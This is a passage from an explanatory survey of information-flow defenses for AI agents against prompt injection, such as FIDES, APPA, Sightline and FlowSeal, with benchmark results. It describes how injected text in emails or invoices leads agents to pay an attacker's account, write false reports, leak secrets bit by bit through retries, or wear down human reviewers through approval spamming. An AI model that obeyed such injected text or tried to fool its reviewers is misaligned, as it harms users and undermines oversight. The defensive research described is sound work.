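NeuroTaint audits a run after the agent has acted, adding about a quarter of a second on average, so it wouldn't stop a payment to account C. It could help a bank or an employer trace the payment back to a particular invoice, even one the agent read days earlier.

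NeuroTaint also examines only the sink calls that the agent made, and FIDES checks labels only when the agent proposes a call. Neither can detect an action that the agent left out because of untrusted text. For example, if an email falsely claims that someone has already paid the plumber's invoice, the agent may finish without paying it. Intent comparison has an advantage here, because a judge that compares the finished run with the request could detect that the agent never made the payment the user requested.

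## Label creep and the ways to contain it

Suppose the user gives the agent three small jobs in one message: find out when the plumber is coming, pay 600 euros of rent to account R, and cancel Thursday's dentist appointment. The plumber's arrival time is in an email. If the agent keeps one label for its whole context, and consequential calls need a trusted one, the run goes like this:

| Step | Context before the step | Outcome |
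|---|---|---|
| Open the plumber's email | T | Allowed, and the context becomes U |
| Pay 600 euros to account R | U | Refused |
| Cancel the dentist appointment | U | Refused |
| Tell the user when the plumber is coming | U | Allowed, since the check covers only tool calls |

The two calls were refused even though the email contained no attack and the user had typed everything the agent needed to make them. Security researchers call this label creep, the spread of restrictive labels until they block useful actions.

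The agent could have paid the rent before opening the email, but an agent that can't see the labels has no reason to choose that order, and the user may only remember the rent later in the conversation. Reading trusted files afterwards doesn't help either. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *APPA* that when a call fails because the context is too untrusted or too secret, no further reading can fix it, since each new item leaves the label unchanged or makes it more restrictive. With only the labels T and U, one email puts the agent in its most restricted state for the rest of the conversation. Starting a new conversation would clear the label, but the agent would also forget what it had learned.

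### Hiding untrusted fields in variables

The full version of FIDES tries to keep the context trusted by not showing the model anything that would change its label. Costa and colleagues describe the procedure roughly as follows:

1. A tool returns a result in which each field has its own label.
2. If a field's label is more restrictive than the context's, FIDES stores the field and shows the model a variable name in its place. The model sees the other fields as usual.
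3. The model can use the variable name as an argument in a later call. FIDES substitutes the stored value, with its original label, just before the policy check.
4. If the model needs something from the hidden text, such as a summary, it can put a question to a quarantined model. The answer goes into a new variable, whose label joins those of the context and the text.
5. If the model has to read the text itself, it can expand the variable. The context then takes on the variable's label, and creep sets in as before.

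FIDES, unlike Willison's dual-model pattern, hides only data that would change the label, so the agent can still see that an email arrived on Tuesday if the timestamp is trusted.

With this procedure, all three of the user's jobs succeed. The body of the plumber's email goes into one variable, the quarantined model extracts the arrival time into a second, and the agent puts the second variable in its reply. The context stays trusted, so the rent payment and the cancellation go through.

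A harder case would be a request to cancel the dentist appointment only if the plumber is coming on Thursday, because the agent would have to learn from the email whether the plumber is coming before it could choose its next call.

### What FIDES recovered on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested several designs on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, averaging over five runs. They labelled as untrusted every field that an injection task targeted. They used a fixed attack that assumes the attacker knows which tools the agent has.

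The baselines were the plain agent with one label for its whole context, a "variables only" agent that can pass hidden values along but can't read them, and Tool Filter, a defense in which the model starts by discarding tools it is unlikely to need. Tool Filter allowed 20 successful injections. The table gives the other results, with utility measured on tasks without an attack.

| Design | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
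|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Plain agent, checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Variables only, checks | 0 | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The team determined the injection counts by reviewing every success that AgentDojo reported. The benchmark's code had counted 160 for the plain agent without checks, 20 for the same agent with checks, and 3 for FIDES with checks. Some of the discounted cases were scoring errors, where the benchmark counted a call that the policy had blocked. Others were harmless actions that the policy permits, such as adding a calendar event with no participants. In a third group, the injection made the agent recommend a particular hotel to the user, which is arguably a real success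 for the attacker, but a check on tool calls could not prevent it.

Hiding text stopped most attacks even without any checks, because the model that chose the actions rarely saw the injection. The remaining 21 could succeed because nothing prevented the model from expanding a variable and continuing. With the checks on, FIDES completed many more tasks than the plain agent in three of the four suites. Under attack, FIDES completed 41.9% of Slack tasks and the plain agent completed 9.5%.

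Travel is the exception, because the policy allows many travel tools in an untrusted context, so the checks did not hurt the plain agent there. FIDES still had to work through variables, and GPT-4o was not very good at that. It confused variable names, and in one Slack task it made its context untrusted by listing the channels even though the user had already named the right one.

Better models reduce this drawback. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES with checks completed 68.0% of travel tasks. Across the four suites, it beat the plain agent with checks by 16 percentage points with o1, compared with 8 points with GPT-4o.

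With GPT-4o, the average score fell about 24 points from the plain agent to FIDES without checks, and another 11 when the checks were turned on. With o1, the same two steps lowered it by about 6 and 17 points. So the stronger model had mostly learned to handle the variables, and the remaining loss came largely from tasks that the policy forbids. The banking score rose only from 52.5% to 56.2%. Both models are old, but a better model still couldn't complete those forbidden tasks.

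Some of the successes were lucky. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The agent could see amounts and dates but not the hidden descriptions. It decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password. The variables-only agent also got credit for tasks where the right response was to do nothing, which may help explain why it slightly outscored FIDES in banking.

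For payments, the evaluation was more permissive than the policy for consequential actions that Costa and colleagues define earlier in the paper, because it checked the label on the choice of tool but not the labels on the arguments. Under wording (b), "Pay the plumber's invoice", FIDES could therefore hide the invoice in a variable, have the quarantined model extract the account number, and make the transfer from a trusted context. The money would go to whichever account the invoice names, whether that is the honest plumber's or account C. Requiring a trusted payee would stop both payments, so some of the utility that FIDES recovered depends on leaving the arguments unchecked.

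### Dropping the labels of inputs that didn't matter

Hiding text prevents a label from spreading, while permissive propagation tries to remove the label afterwards if the output didn't depend on the text that carried it. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for the population of New York City. The agent finds a trusted source and an untrusted one. The trusted source is enough to answer the question, but ordinary propagation still marks the answer as untrusted.

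Their method works like this when there are only two labels:

1. The model produces an output y from the full context C.
2. The software removes the untrusted items, leaving a smaller context C′, and measures how likely the model finds y now.
3. If y is still likely enough, the model runs again on C′ and produces a new output y′.
4. The software discards y and passes on y′ with the trusted label.

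"Likely enough" means that

U(y | C) − U(y | C′) ≤ λ,

where U is the negative of the perplexity, a measure of how surprising the model finds a text. If p₁, …, pₙ are the probabilities of the n tokens in y, the perplexity is (p₁ · … · pₙ)^(−1/n). Suppose the tokens have a typical probability (their geometric mean) of 0.9 with the full context and 0.8 without the untrusted items. The perplexity rises from 1.11 to 1.25, a difference of 0.14, which is within the λ of 0.2 that the team used for agents. If the typical probability fell to 0.5, the perplexity would be 2, and the output would keep its untrusted label.

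The guarantee comes from the last two steps. The likelihood test is only an estimate, and a clever injection might distort it. But the output that continues through the system comes from a run that never included the untrusted text. A wrong estimate can therefore make y′ less useful, but it can't put the attacker's words behind a trusted label. AttriGuard also reruns the agent, but its second run still includes a rewritten version of the untrusted text, so it can't offer the same assurance. (Untrusted text can still affect whether the software uses the smaller context at all, which is a small implicit flow.)

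Of 40 hand-written agent conversations, 20 allowed a better label. The method found it in 17 of those with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and in 19 with the 70-billion-parameter version. Asking the models which sources had mattered worked in 9 and 16 cases, respectively. The method did worse in a larger test on news articles. The restrictive label was correct for 2,818 of the 3,465 questions, and for the other 647, the method found a better label 57% of the time with the smaller model and 39% with the larger.

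In the opening example, this method would allow both refused calls, because the agent would propose to pay the rent and cancel the dentist even without the plumber's email. It would also allow the payment in wording (a), where the user supplies the amount and account B, unless the payment includes a reference number from the invoice. It can't help with (b), because the agent needs the invoice to identify the payee.

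With two labels, the method adds a scoring pass and, if the test succeeds, a second run. With many overlapping sets of permitted readers, the number of model calls can grow exponentially with the number of documents. But if the label required by the next tool is already known, the system can skip the search and give the model only the items that qualify. Siddiqui and colleagues also warn that an attacker could add distracting material that keeps the label restrictive. This could stop the agent from doing its job, though it wouldn't hijack the agent.

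A newer approach avoids the extra runs by looking inside the model. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, use attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information from one position in a text to another. They prove that a small change at position s can change what an attention head outputs at a later position t by at most

a · c,

where a is the attention weight that t gives to s, and c depends on the model and the text. Where no chain of attention leads from an input to the output, a small change to that input has no effect. Real models pay at least a little attention to everything, however, and a faint weight can hide an input that decides the answer. A model may also attend strongly to something it doesn't use.

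Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use. It sets its threshold so that it should miss no more than a chosen share of true influences. With that share set to 1%, it missed about 1% and removed between 43.9% and 65.6% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. Its AUROC on duplicated content was at least 99%, compared with 54.0% to 68.8% for leave-one-out tests, which remove one piece at a time. In an agent with information-flow control, Sightline removed about half of the label creep, and no attack call got past the integrity policy.

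Those results are impressive for a single pass of 0.12 to 0.20 seconds, but Sightline's guarantee is weaker than Siddiqui and colleagues'. It holds on average for calls that resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and an attacker can write text that doesn't resemble them. Sightline also keeps the original output instead of generating a new one, so if it misses an influence, the agent may act on the attacker's text under a trusted label.

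Containing label creep may also help less in simple applications than in agents. In the open-source programs that Xu and colleagues studied, only 12–14% of the inputs to a model call did not reach the output. The share is probably higher in agents, because their context accumulates old emails and files.

### Reading untrusted text in a disposable branch

APPA, the system from Kravchenko and colleagues, lets an agent fork a temporary copy of itself to read untrusted text. The child copy starts with the parent's conversation so far and the parent's label. If it didn't inherit the label, an agent that had read something secret could escape the restriction by forking. After the fork, whatever the child reads affects only the child's label.

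The parent can discard the child and continue with its own label unchanged. If it instead accepts a value v from the child, the parent's label L becomes L ⊔ label(v). Accepting an ordinary summary of an untrusted email would therefore reintroduce label creep, so APPA also provides a more restricted way to return an answer. Before the child reads anything, the parent fixes the answer's format, which can include yes-or-no values, numbers within a range, and choices from a list, but no free text.

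For example, a support agent has to read a public issue tracker and then update an internal database. It forks a child that reads the page and may return only a ticket number, a severity level and a component name. The software checks the format of these fields and discards the child's conversation, along with any injected command from the page.

A hijacked child can still report a critical fault as minor and pass the format check. Kravchenko and colleagues say that the check limits the shape of an answer but doesn't establish its truth. The value stays untrusted unless whoever runs the system has decided to treat answers through this exit as trusted, as in the support example. They could reasonably do so for the plumber's arrival time, because a wrong hour does little harm. An account number is a much worse candidate, because B and C both fit its fixed format.

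Branches also confine only what the agent has read. If a child has already sent an email, discarding the child does not undo it. APPA keeps one record of completed actions for all branches, so an email that a child sent counts toward a rule that allows only one release email.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) has a similar mechanism, in which a sub-agent returns a labelled result and the main agent's label rises only if it reads that result. Unlike a quarantined model, the sub-agent can use tools, because the label check restricts what it may do after reading untrusted text.

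When APPA blocks a call, it lists the ways the agent can proceed. Besides forking, the agent may be able to complete a missing step, run the data through an approved cleaning tool, or request approval that covers only that exact call.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They used 24 tasks from AgentThreatBench, an existing security benchmark, and 20 office scenarios of their own, called Bench-Corp. In half of the runs, the system prompt encouraged the agent to follow instructions it found in documents, so the outcome depended less on the model's own resistance. APPA completed 64.2–76.7% of AgentThreatBench tasks and 87–91% of Bench-Corp tasks, depending on the model and prompt. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. Without enforcement, the same agent completed 88–93% of Bench-Corp tasks, and attacks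 succeeded in 30–38% of runs.

The team then tested the system with parts removed, using GPT-5.6 Luna on Bench-Corp. Utility fell from 88.0% to 56.5% without branches and to 35.0% without the listed remedies, while attack success stayed at zero. This is good evidence that the system is usable because it has ways of recovering from a block. The zero attack success is harder to interpret because the 1,320 runs repeat 44 tasks, the attack texts weren't adapted to APPA, and Bench-Corp was built around the problems that APPA addresses.

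In the same experiments, two configurations of FIDES did much worse on Bench-Corp, with 36–46% utility and 26–35% attack success. But their policies left out many of the rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as exact recipients and required approvals. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the policies than about hidden variables.

Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo partly because its tasks usually end soon after the agent reads something and acts on it. In such short tasks, a restrictive label has few later actions to block, so the FIDES results on AgentDojo probably understate how much label creep limits an agent in a long working session.

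### Dividing the work among several agents

A company could make the separation permanent by giving one agent access to the email and another access to the bank account. Each agent has its own context, so a label on one needn't affect the other until they communicate. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates how labels spread through such groups of agents, without running any language models.

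Each simulated task τ is a set of tool calls, some of which depend on the results of others. The simulation assigns the calls to agents connected in a network G. Certain calls introduce a high-sensitivity label. An agent that receives labelled information keeps the label from then on, even if it only passes the information along, and nothing ever relaxes a label. The measure of lost utility is

L(τ, G) = (number of high-sensitivity tool calls) / (total number of tool calls),

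where a call counts if it introduces the label or runs in an agent that already has it. To separate the effect of the network from that of the task, they compare it with G_min, a network that has a direct link between every two agents that need to exchange results, and no others:

L_excess(τ, G) = L(τ, G) − L(τ, G_min).

If 12 of 20 calls are high-sensitivity in the real network and 10 would be high-sensitivity in G_min, the loss is 0.6 and the excess is 0.1.

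Denser networks, meaning those with a larger share of the possible links, almost always lost less utility. Across nine network designs with five working agents, the Spearman rank correlation between density and lost utility reached −0.96. Sparse networks lose more because information has to pass through agents that don't need it, and each of them picks up the label. With 4 sensitive calls out of 20, a star-shaped network, in which everything passes through one coordinating agent, had an excess loss of about 5 percentage points, while a network with every possible link had essentially none.

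But every link has to be monitored, and Gregory and colleagues measure the security burden by the number of links. Fully connecting 5 agents takes 10 links, while fully connecting 20 takes 190. They suggest that sparser random networks can perform almost as well as a full one, and give an example design that would need 70% fewer links on average. In the five-agent test, however, the network they drew from that design happened to have 7 of the 10 possible links, so it saved only 30%.

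Using more agents and giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents each reduced the loss. Neither eliminated it, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design isn't enough without some way of relaxing labels. That conclusion follows partly from how they define the loss. A call that introduces a sensitive label always counts as lost, so with 10 sensitive calls out of 20, no network could reduce the loss below 50%. In a real system, the policy would allow many of those calls.

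The conclusion still holds for tasks that need the sensitive information. A separate email agent would keep the plumber's message about Thursday away from the agent that pays the rent. But to pay the plumber's invoice, the two agents have to exchange the account number, and its label goes with it.

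## Declassification and endorsement: when a label may be relaxed

If transfers require a trusted payee, the plumber can be paid only if someone relaxes the label on the account number. *Nonmalleable Information Flow*, a 2017 technical report, calls any such relaxation downgrading and separates declassification, which relaxes a confidentiality label, from endorsement, which treats information as more trustworthy than whatever influenced it.

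Suppose the plumber needs the garden gate code, which is in a note that only the user may read. Sending the code requires declassification, which risks revealing it to the wrong person. Paying into the account listed on the plumber's invoice requires endorsement, which risks trusting a false account number. Sending the gate code to an address that appears only in a stranger's email would require both declassifying the code and endorsing the address.

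*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes endorsement as trusting selected data for a defined purpose. For example, a user could accept the account number on an invoice for one payment without accepting the rest of the invoice as instructions. The difficulty is deciding who or what may grant such an exception.

### Releases that untrusted data did not cause

Sending the plumber the gate code is an intentional release if the user asked the agent to do it, but not if a stranger's email caused the agent to send it. Robust declassification turns this difference into a rule. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* (2026) explains the rule informally by saying that an attacker who interferes should learn no more than one who only watches.

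The formal version comes from Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic (2006), in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*. Let c[a] be a program whose untrusted parts the attacker has filled with a. Let M₁ and M₂ be two versions of the stored data, and let ≈ mean that the attacker sees no difference. The program is robust if, for all M₁, M₂, a and a′,

c[a] on M₁ ≈ c[a] on M₂ implies c[a′] on M₁ ≈ c[a′] on M₂.

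For an agent, *a* could be the text of the stranger's email. If the agent reveals nothing about the gate code when the email is harmless, it must also reveal nothing when the email is malicious. Unlike non-interference, this rule lets the user order a release.

Costa and colleagues point out that the FIDES policy for consequential actions, used without the confidentiality policy, gives a form of robust declassification. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES. Prudentia may send data out if it made the decision in a trusted context, or if every recipient may already read the data. It could therefore send the plumber the gate code when the user asks. After reading a stranger's email in full, however, it could send the plumber only what the plumber was already allowed to see.

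The counterpart rule for endorsement, called transparent endorsement, lets a value become trusted only if its supplier could read it. This would stop a bidder in a sealed auction from submitting a bid derived from a rival's hidden one. It doesn't help with the invoice, because the attacker who wrote account C into it knows the number.

### Answers in a fixed format

Hiding an email in a variable isn't enough when the agent needs a fact from it to choose its next call, as in the request to cancel the dentist appointment only if the plumber is coming on Thursday. Costa and colleagues propose a way to reveal just that fact:

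1. The planner asks a quarantined model whether the plumber is coming on Thursday, and requires a yes-or-no answer.
2. Constrained decoding, which prevents a model from generating anything outside a given format, enforces the requirement.
3. FIDES stores the answer with a label that includes its type, such as (U, bool).
4. The planner reads the answer. The policy may then allow the cancellation, because the only untrusted thing in the context is a yes or a no.

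The types form an order based on how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string.

A policy can accept an untrusted bool but refuse an untrusted string. Costa and colleagues call this an escape hatch. They left it out of their AgentDojo tests, so the FIDES results don't measure it.

A choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits. A series of n such choices has kⁿ possible outcomes, so it carries at most n log₂ k bits.

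| Answer | Possible outcomes | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| One yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One choice among eight tasks | 8 | 3 bits |
| Ten choices among eight tasks | About 1.07 billion | 30 bits |
| An 18-digit account number | 10¹⁸ | About 59.8 bits |

Sixty yes-or-no answers can therefore encode an account number. The type label alone wouldn't show how much information has accumulated, because the join of bool with bool is still bool. To limit the total, a system has to count the answers separately.

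*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows how repetition can defeat a one-bit limit. CaMeL's interpreter tracks information flow, but the ordinary retry loop around it does not. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can leak the whole secret one bit at a time.

They also object that when FIDES admits a small value, nobody can tell from that run whether it was a harmless exception or a real leak. Their programming language requires an explicit `endorse` command, so a reviewer can find every exception in the code, but must still decide whether each one is justified. They prove that relaxing integrity with `endorse` leaves the confidentiality guarantee intact.

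### When one bit is enough

Limiting capacity restricts how much an attacker can communicate, not how much damage they can do. Suppose the user says, "If the plumber has finished, release the 2,400 euro deposit. Otherwise, hold it." The agent needs only one bit from the plumber's email, but a false yes costs 2,400 euros. Choosing one of 256 greeting cards takes eight bits, but a bad choice does little harm.

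An attacker who controls the answer will pick the worst branch. If the branches would cause harms h₁ to hₖ, the worst case is

max(h₁, …, hₖ),

however small log₂ k is. A yes-or-no answer is safe to endorse when the user could live with either branch being the wrong one.

Costa and colleagues' own example shows a further gap. The user wants a calendar event created if an email requests a meeting. The quarantined model first answers yes or no, then extracts the details into a variable that goes straight to the calendar tool. The one-bit limit applies only to the decision to create an event, so the email's sender still chooses the time and participants.

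*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) tests attacks that exploit this gap on agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. In 78 tasks, the attacker supplied a false value of the same type as the correct one, such as a lookalike email address for a colleague, and a format check would have accepted every false value. With GPT-5.6 Luna and no protection, 38.5% of these attacks succeeded.

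### Asking the user

A person can grant exceptions that a format check can't. In Prudentia, the agent can ask the user to endorse a piece of data or to approve a particular call. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten jobs. The agent asks only once if the user endorses the email, but ten times if the user approves each call. Prudentia has no similar shortcut for declassification, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

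Prudentia also shows the agent the labels and policies so that it can take them into account when planning. With OpenAI's o4-mini on AgentDojo, this reduced the number of requests for human approval across all successfully completed tasks from 36.8 with FIDES to 19.2. The completion rate fell from 75.7% to 73.2%. Kolluri and colleagues counted the points where the agent would have had to request approval and assumed, without testing this on people, that a person would approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones.

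That assumption matters most for endorsement. If an attacker has added an eleventh job to the list, a user who endorses the email has to notice it before endorsing, because the agent will then treat the whole email as trusted. A user who approves each call gets a separate chance to notice the added job.

Asking users for approval less often should reduce approval fatigue, the automatic clicking that Willison worries about, but users could still be deceived. In Prudentia, ordinary software determines when an action needs approval, so an injection can't suppress the request, but an attacker may still influence what it shows. Kolluri and colleagues suggest displaying the data's labels and origin. When approving a payment, the user could then see that the account number came from an untrusted invoice, but would still need some way to check the number.

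Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, simulated what happens when the reviewer gets tired. Their simulated reviewer catches a bad call with probability

h = 0.9 · max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) · 0.93ᵏ,

where L is the average number of harmless requests per task and k counts the attacker's earlier attempts and requests. If L is 0.57, the reviewer catches about 75% of bad calls at first and 36% after ten earlier attempts. A hijacked agent can exploit this by asking again and again, which they call approval spamming.

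The simulation also includes taint tracking, a simple form of provenance tracking. Once the agent has read something untrusted, less serious actions need approval too. The table shows the results for a model that always obeys the attacker. The policy monitor is ordinary software that limits the agent to the actions its task needs.

| Defense | Runs with a severe action | Average harm, from 0 to 10 |
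|---|---|---|
| Approval and taint tracking | 100% | 10.00 |
| The same, with at most one request per run | 17.3% | 2.25 |
| Policy monitor | 0% | 0.69 |
| Policy monitor, approval and taint tracking | 0% | 0.26 |

With approval alone, severe actions occurred in 92.6% of runs, even without fatigue or spamming effects. A reviewer who has an independent 10% chance of missing each bad request has a 93% chance of missing at least one of 25 bad requests. Limiting the number of requests helps because it gives the reviewer fewer chances to miss one.

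When the monitor checked actions first, asking for approval of only the most serious ones added nothing, since the monitor had already blocked the bad ones. Reviewing less serious actions after the agent had read untrusted data reduced attack success from 23.1% to 8.7% and required 0.57 approval requests per harmless task. When taint tracking failed completely, average harm returned to 0.69, the same as with the monitor alone.

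These figures depend on an invented reviewer, so they are better evidence about how the layers interact than about how often real people make mistakes. Aljumaily and colleagues also tested the monitor with two real models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attacked runs, respectively, and the monitor let the attack succeed in 1.3% and 7.7%. Every success came from one task, in which the agent was allowed to write a report and the attacker made it write a false one. A payment to the wrong account has the same structure, because the user wants the action but its content is false.

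### Checking a value against an independent expectation

A fixed rule can also grant exceptions, and it avoids the problem of human fatigue. Seip and colleagues built such rules into SA-CUA, a computer-use agent that hides untrusted parts of the screen from its planner. Their principle, robust endorsement, requires that the untrusted value not influence the system's expectations or how it checks the value.

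In one example, a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. To check the name, a component that hasn't seen it first uses trusted sources, such as the user's request, a contact book or the planner's own knowledge, to work out what to expect. Ordinary code then compares the name with that expectation. Asking another model whether the name looks right would be weaker, because an attacker could word the name to persuade the model. When code makes the comparison, the attacker can make it fail but can't get a value of their choice accepted, provided that the expectation is correct.

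No attack on SA-CUA succeeded in the tests. On the 78 tasks with false values, it completed 50.9% with Qwen3.8-27B, close to the unprotected agent's 53.4%, and its other runs failed without causing harm. A version of CaMeL adapted to computer use completed 18.8%. But on a set of ordinary computer tasks, SA-CUA completed 30.6%, compared with 58.3% for the unprotected agent. It often had nothing independent to check a value against. The team also accepted GitHub as a trusted source for checking software, even though anyone can publish there, because some tasks would otherwise have been impossible.

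This method would work well for wording (a), "Pay 240 euros to account B for the plumber's invoice." The user's request names the expected account, so the check accepts B and rejects C even if the agent copies the number from the invoice. For wording (b), "Pay the plumber's invoice", a contact book containing B would supply the expected account, but like a list of saved payees, it can't help with a new plumber.

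### Letting a model judge the content

A fixed comparison is a poor fit for free text, because the same secret can appear in many different words. FlowSeal, which Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, published in September, uses a language model for this part of the decision. It protects private records from outsiders who try to talk an agent into revealing them:

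1. The user, or an automated tool, registers the sensitive records along with their owners and permitted recipients.
2. Ordinary software notes which records the agent reads. Anything derived from them inherits their restrictions.
3. Before any text leaves, the software checks the recipient. It allows trusted recipients and refuses blacklisted ones.
4. If the recipient is unknown, a separate model receives the relevant records and the proposed text, but not the conversation. It answers only SAFE or BLOCKED.
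5. If the answer is BLOCKED, the agent can ask the owner of the records for permission.

Shim and colleagues call step 4 declassification, but SAFE is supposed to mean that the text contains nothing derived from a protected record, so the model is mostly correcting a label that was too restrictive. Releasing an actual secret requires the owner's consent in step 5.

In one attack used to test FlowSeal, an outsider asks the agent to tidy a shared page by deleting false statements about someone's health. The agent writes nothing secret, but the statements it leaves reveal the truth, which is an implicit flow. This attack leaked 75.6% of the sensitive items when the agent's prompt required identity checks and consent, compared with 2.3% under FlowSeal. Across all eight attacks, FlowSeal kept leakage between 0% and 3.3%. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best prompt-based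 defense.

Much of this performance comes from the model's judgement. In a test with another of the team's attacks, the full system leaked 0.5%. With the checker replaced by a constant BLOCKED, leakage was 1.3% but utility fell to zero, because every recipient was unknown and the owners ignored requests for permission. A constant SAFE kept utility at 79.4% but leaked 24.9%. The team's proof of confidentiality also assumes that the checker never wrongly answers SAFE.

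The checker can miss paraphrased secrets, and it sometimes blocks harmless messages that mention a record. FlowSeal also did poorly when disclosure was the right outcome. When owners would have consented if asked, it delivered 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61.0–85.6% for four prompt-based defenses. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agent asking for permission less often.

FlowSeal's threat model excludes prompt injection, so the low leakage doesn't show how it would handle a hijacked agent. The checker doesn't see the conversation, but it reads the proposed text, and an injection could make the agent include an argument for answering SAFE. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects more generally to using a model as the gatekeeper, because there is no precise specification to verify its decisions against.

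### Deciding what the user authorised

Since B and C carry the same label under wording (b), someone or something has to decide whether this untrusted account number may be used for this payment. That depends on what "Pay the plumber's invoice" authorises. If the user meant that the agent should pay whichever account the invoice names, the request covers both B and C. If the user meant that the plumber should get the money, and mentioned the invoice only because it contains the details, the request covers only B, and the agent needs evidence of whose account it is.

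Choosing between these readings is intent comparison, and provenance tracking requires it whenever a label has to be relaxed, whoever is authorized to relax it. A user who approves the transfer makes this judgement directly. A developer who writes a rule accepting saved payees makes it in advance, by guessing what most users would want. SA-CUA's planner makes the same judgement when it turns the request into an expectation. Provenance tracking still helps because it identifies the one value that needs a decision and lets the designer choose what the decision-maker can read.

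Would a narrower question make the judgement safer? Here are four versions for wording (b):

| Question | What the answer is based on | Can the invoice sway the answer? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this transfer serve the request? | The request, the transfer and the invoice | Yes | Pays B or C |
| May the invoice choose the payee? | The request | No | Allows both or neither |
| Does the payee match the plumber's saved account? | The saved account and the proposed payee | Only by causing a mismatch | Pays B if the account is saved |
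| Does the proposed account belong to the plumber? | A reliable record of who owns the account | Not if the record is independent | Pays B |

The second question is safer than the first in one respect, because a model can answer it before anyone opens the invoice. The model may still misread the request, but the attacker can't influence its answer. The third is safer still, since ordinary code can do the comparison. SA-CUA's results fit this pattern, and so do FlowSeal's to some extent, but both systems changed several things at once, so their results don't isolate the effect of asking a narrower question.

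Narrowing the question also doesn't supply missing facts. For a new plumber, only an answer to the fourth question would settle whether to pay, and it would have to come from someone other than the invoice's author, such as a bank that checks account holders' names.

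## Requests that leave the decision to untrusted content

Wording (b), "Pay the plumber's invoice", at least specifies a payment, while wording (c), "Deal with whatever the plumber's email asks", leaves even that open. Many ordinary requests are like (c), such as working through a shared to-do list or answering whatever arrived overnight. Coding agents get them constantly. Developers build these agents to follow a project's documentation, and *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) points out that an agent that stopped trusting the documentation couldn't do its main job.

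### When the next action depends on the data

Costa and colleagues give a formal definition that separates some of these tasks from simpler ones. Take a request, the available tools, and a set D of possible states of the user's data. For each state d, let S(d) contain every sequence of tool calls, ending in a reply, that would complete the task. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every state:

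⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D.

A task is data-dependent if the agent has to learn something about the data before it can choose its calls, and data-independent otherwise. Sending the latest three emails to a colleague on Slack is data-independent, because the agent makes the same two calls whatever the emails contain. Cancelling the dentist appointment only if the plumber is coming on Thursday is data-dependent, because the agent has to find out whether the plumber is coming that day before it can decide whether to cancel.

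Text that the agent passes along in a variable doesn't count as a difference, so wording (b) is data-independent. The agent opens the invoice, has a quarantined model extract the payee and amount, and makes a transfer, whatever the invoice says. Wording (c) is data-dependent because a different email might ask for a photo of the boiler.

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 user tasks by hand:

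| Kind of task | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-independent, without a quarantined model | 47.5% | 0.0% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Data-independent, with a quarantined model | 47.5% | 90.0% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
| Data-dependent | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

The FIDES paper predicts that, with a perfect model, FIDES would complete all the data-independent tasks under the paper's policies, or 56.2% of tasks in banking and 57.1% in Slack. With OpenAI's o1, it completed 56.2% and 54.3%, though these totals may include some lucky guesses on data-dependent tasks.

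Not all data-dependent tasks are as open as (c). In the banking, travel and Slack suites, Costa and colleagues count 18 data-dependent tasks, while Ma and colleagues found only 4 tasks where the user left the action itself open. Much of the gap seems to come from requests such as booking a named hotel if its rating is above 4. In these requests the user has already chosen the action and the condition, so an attacker who fakes a review can only affect whether the booking is made.

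### Accepting a meeting request

Costa and colleagues' meeting-request example shows how much of a data-dependent task FIDES can handle. The user asks the agent to read the top three emails and create a calendar event if any requests a meeting. One email proposes a meeting with Alice and Charlie on Friday at 3pm.

A plain agent needs two calls, one to read the emails and one to create the event with the details it finds there. A policy that accepts only calls the model chose from trusted inputs blocks the second call, because the model has just read three untrusted emails. An agent that can pass variables along but never read them can't do the task, because it can't find out whether anyone requested a meeting.

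With constrained queries, the agent makes five calls:

1. It fetches the emails, which FIDES hides in a variable.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether there is a meeting request, and allows only a yes or a no.
3. It reveals that answer to itself.
4. If the answer is yes, it has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. It creates the event from that variable without reading it.

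Strictly speaking, step 5 still breaks the policy because the planner has seen one untrusted yes-or-no answer. The task therefore needs the relaxed policy for typed answers.

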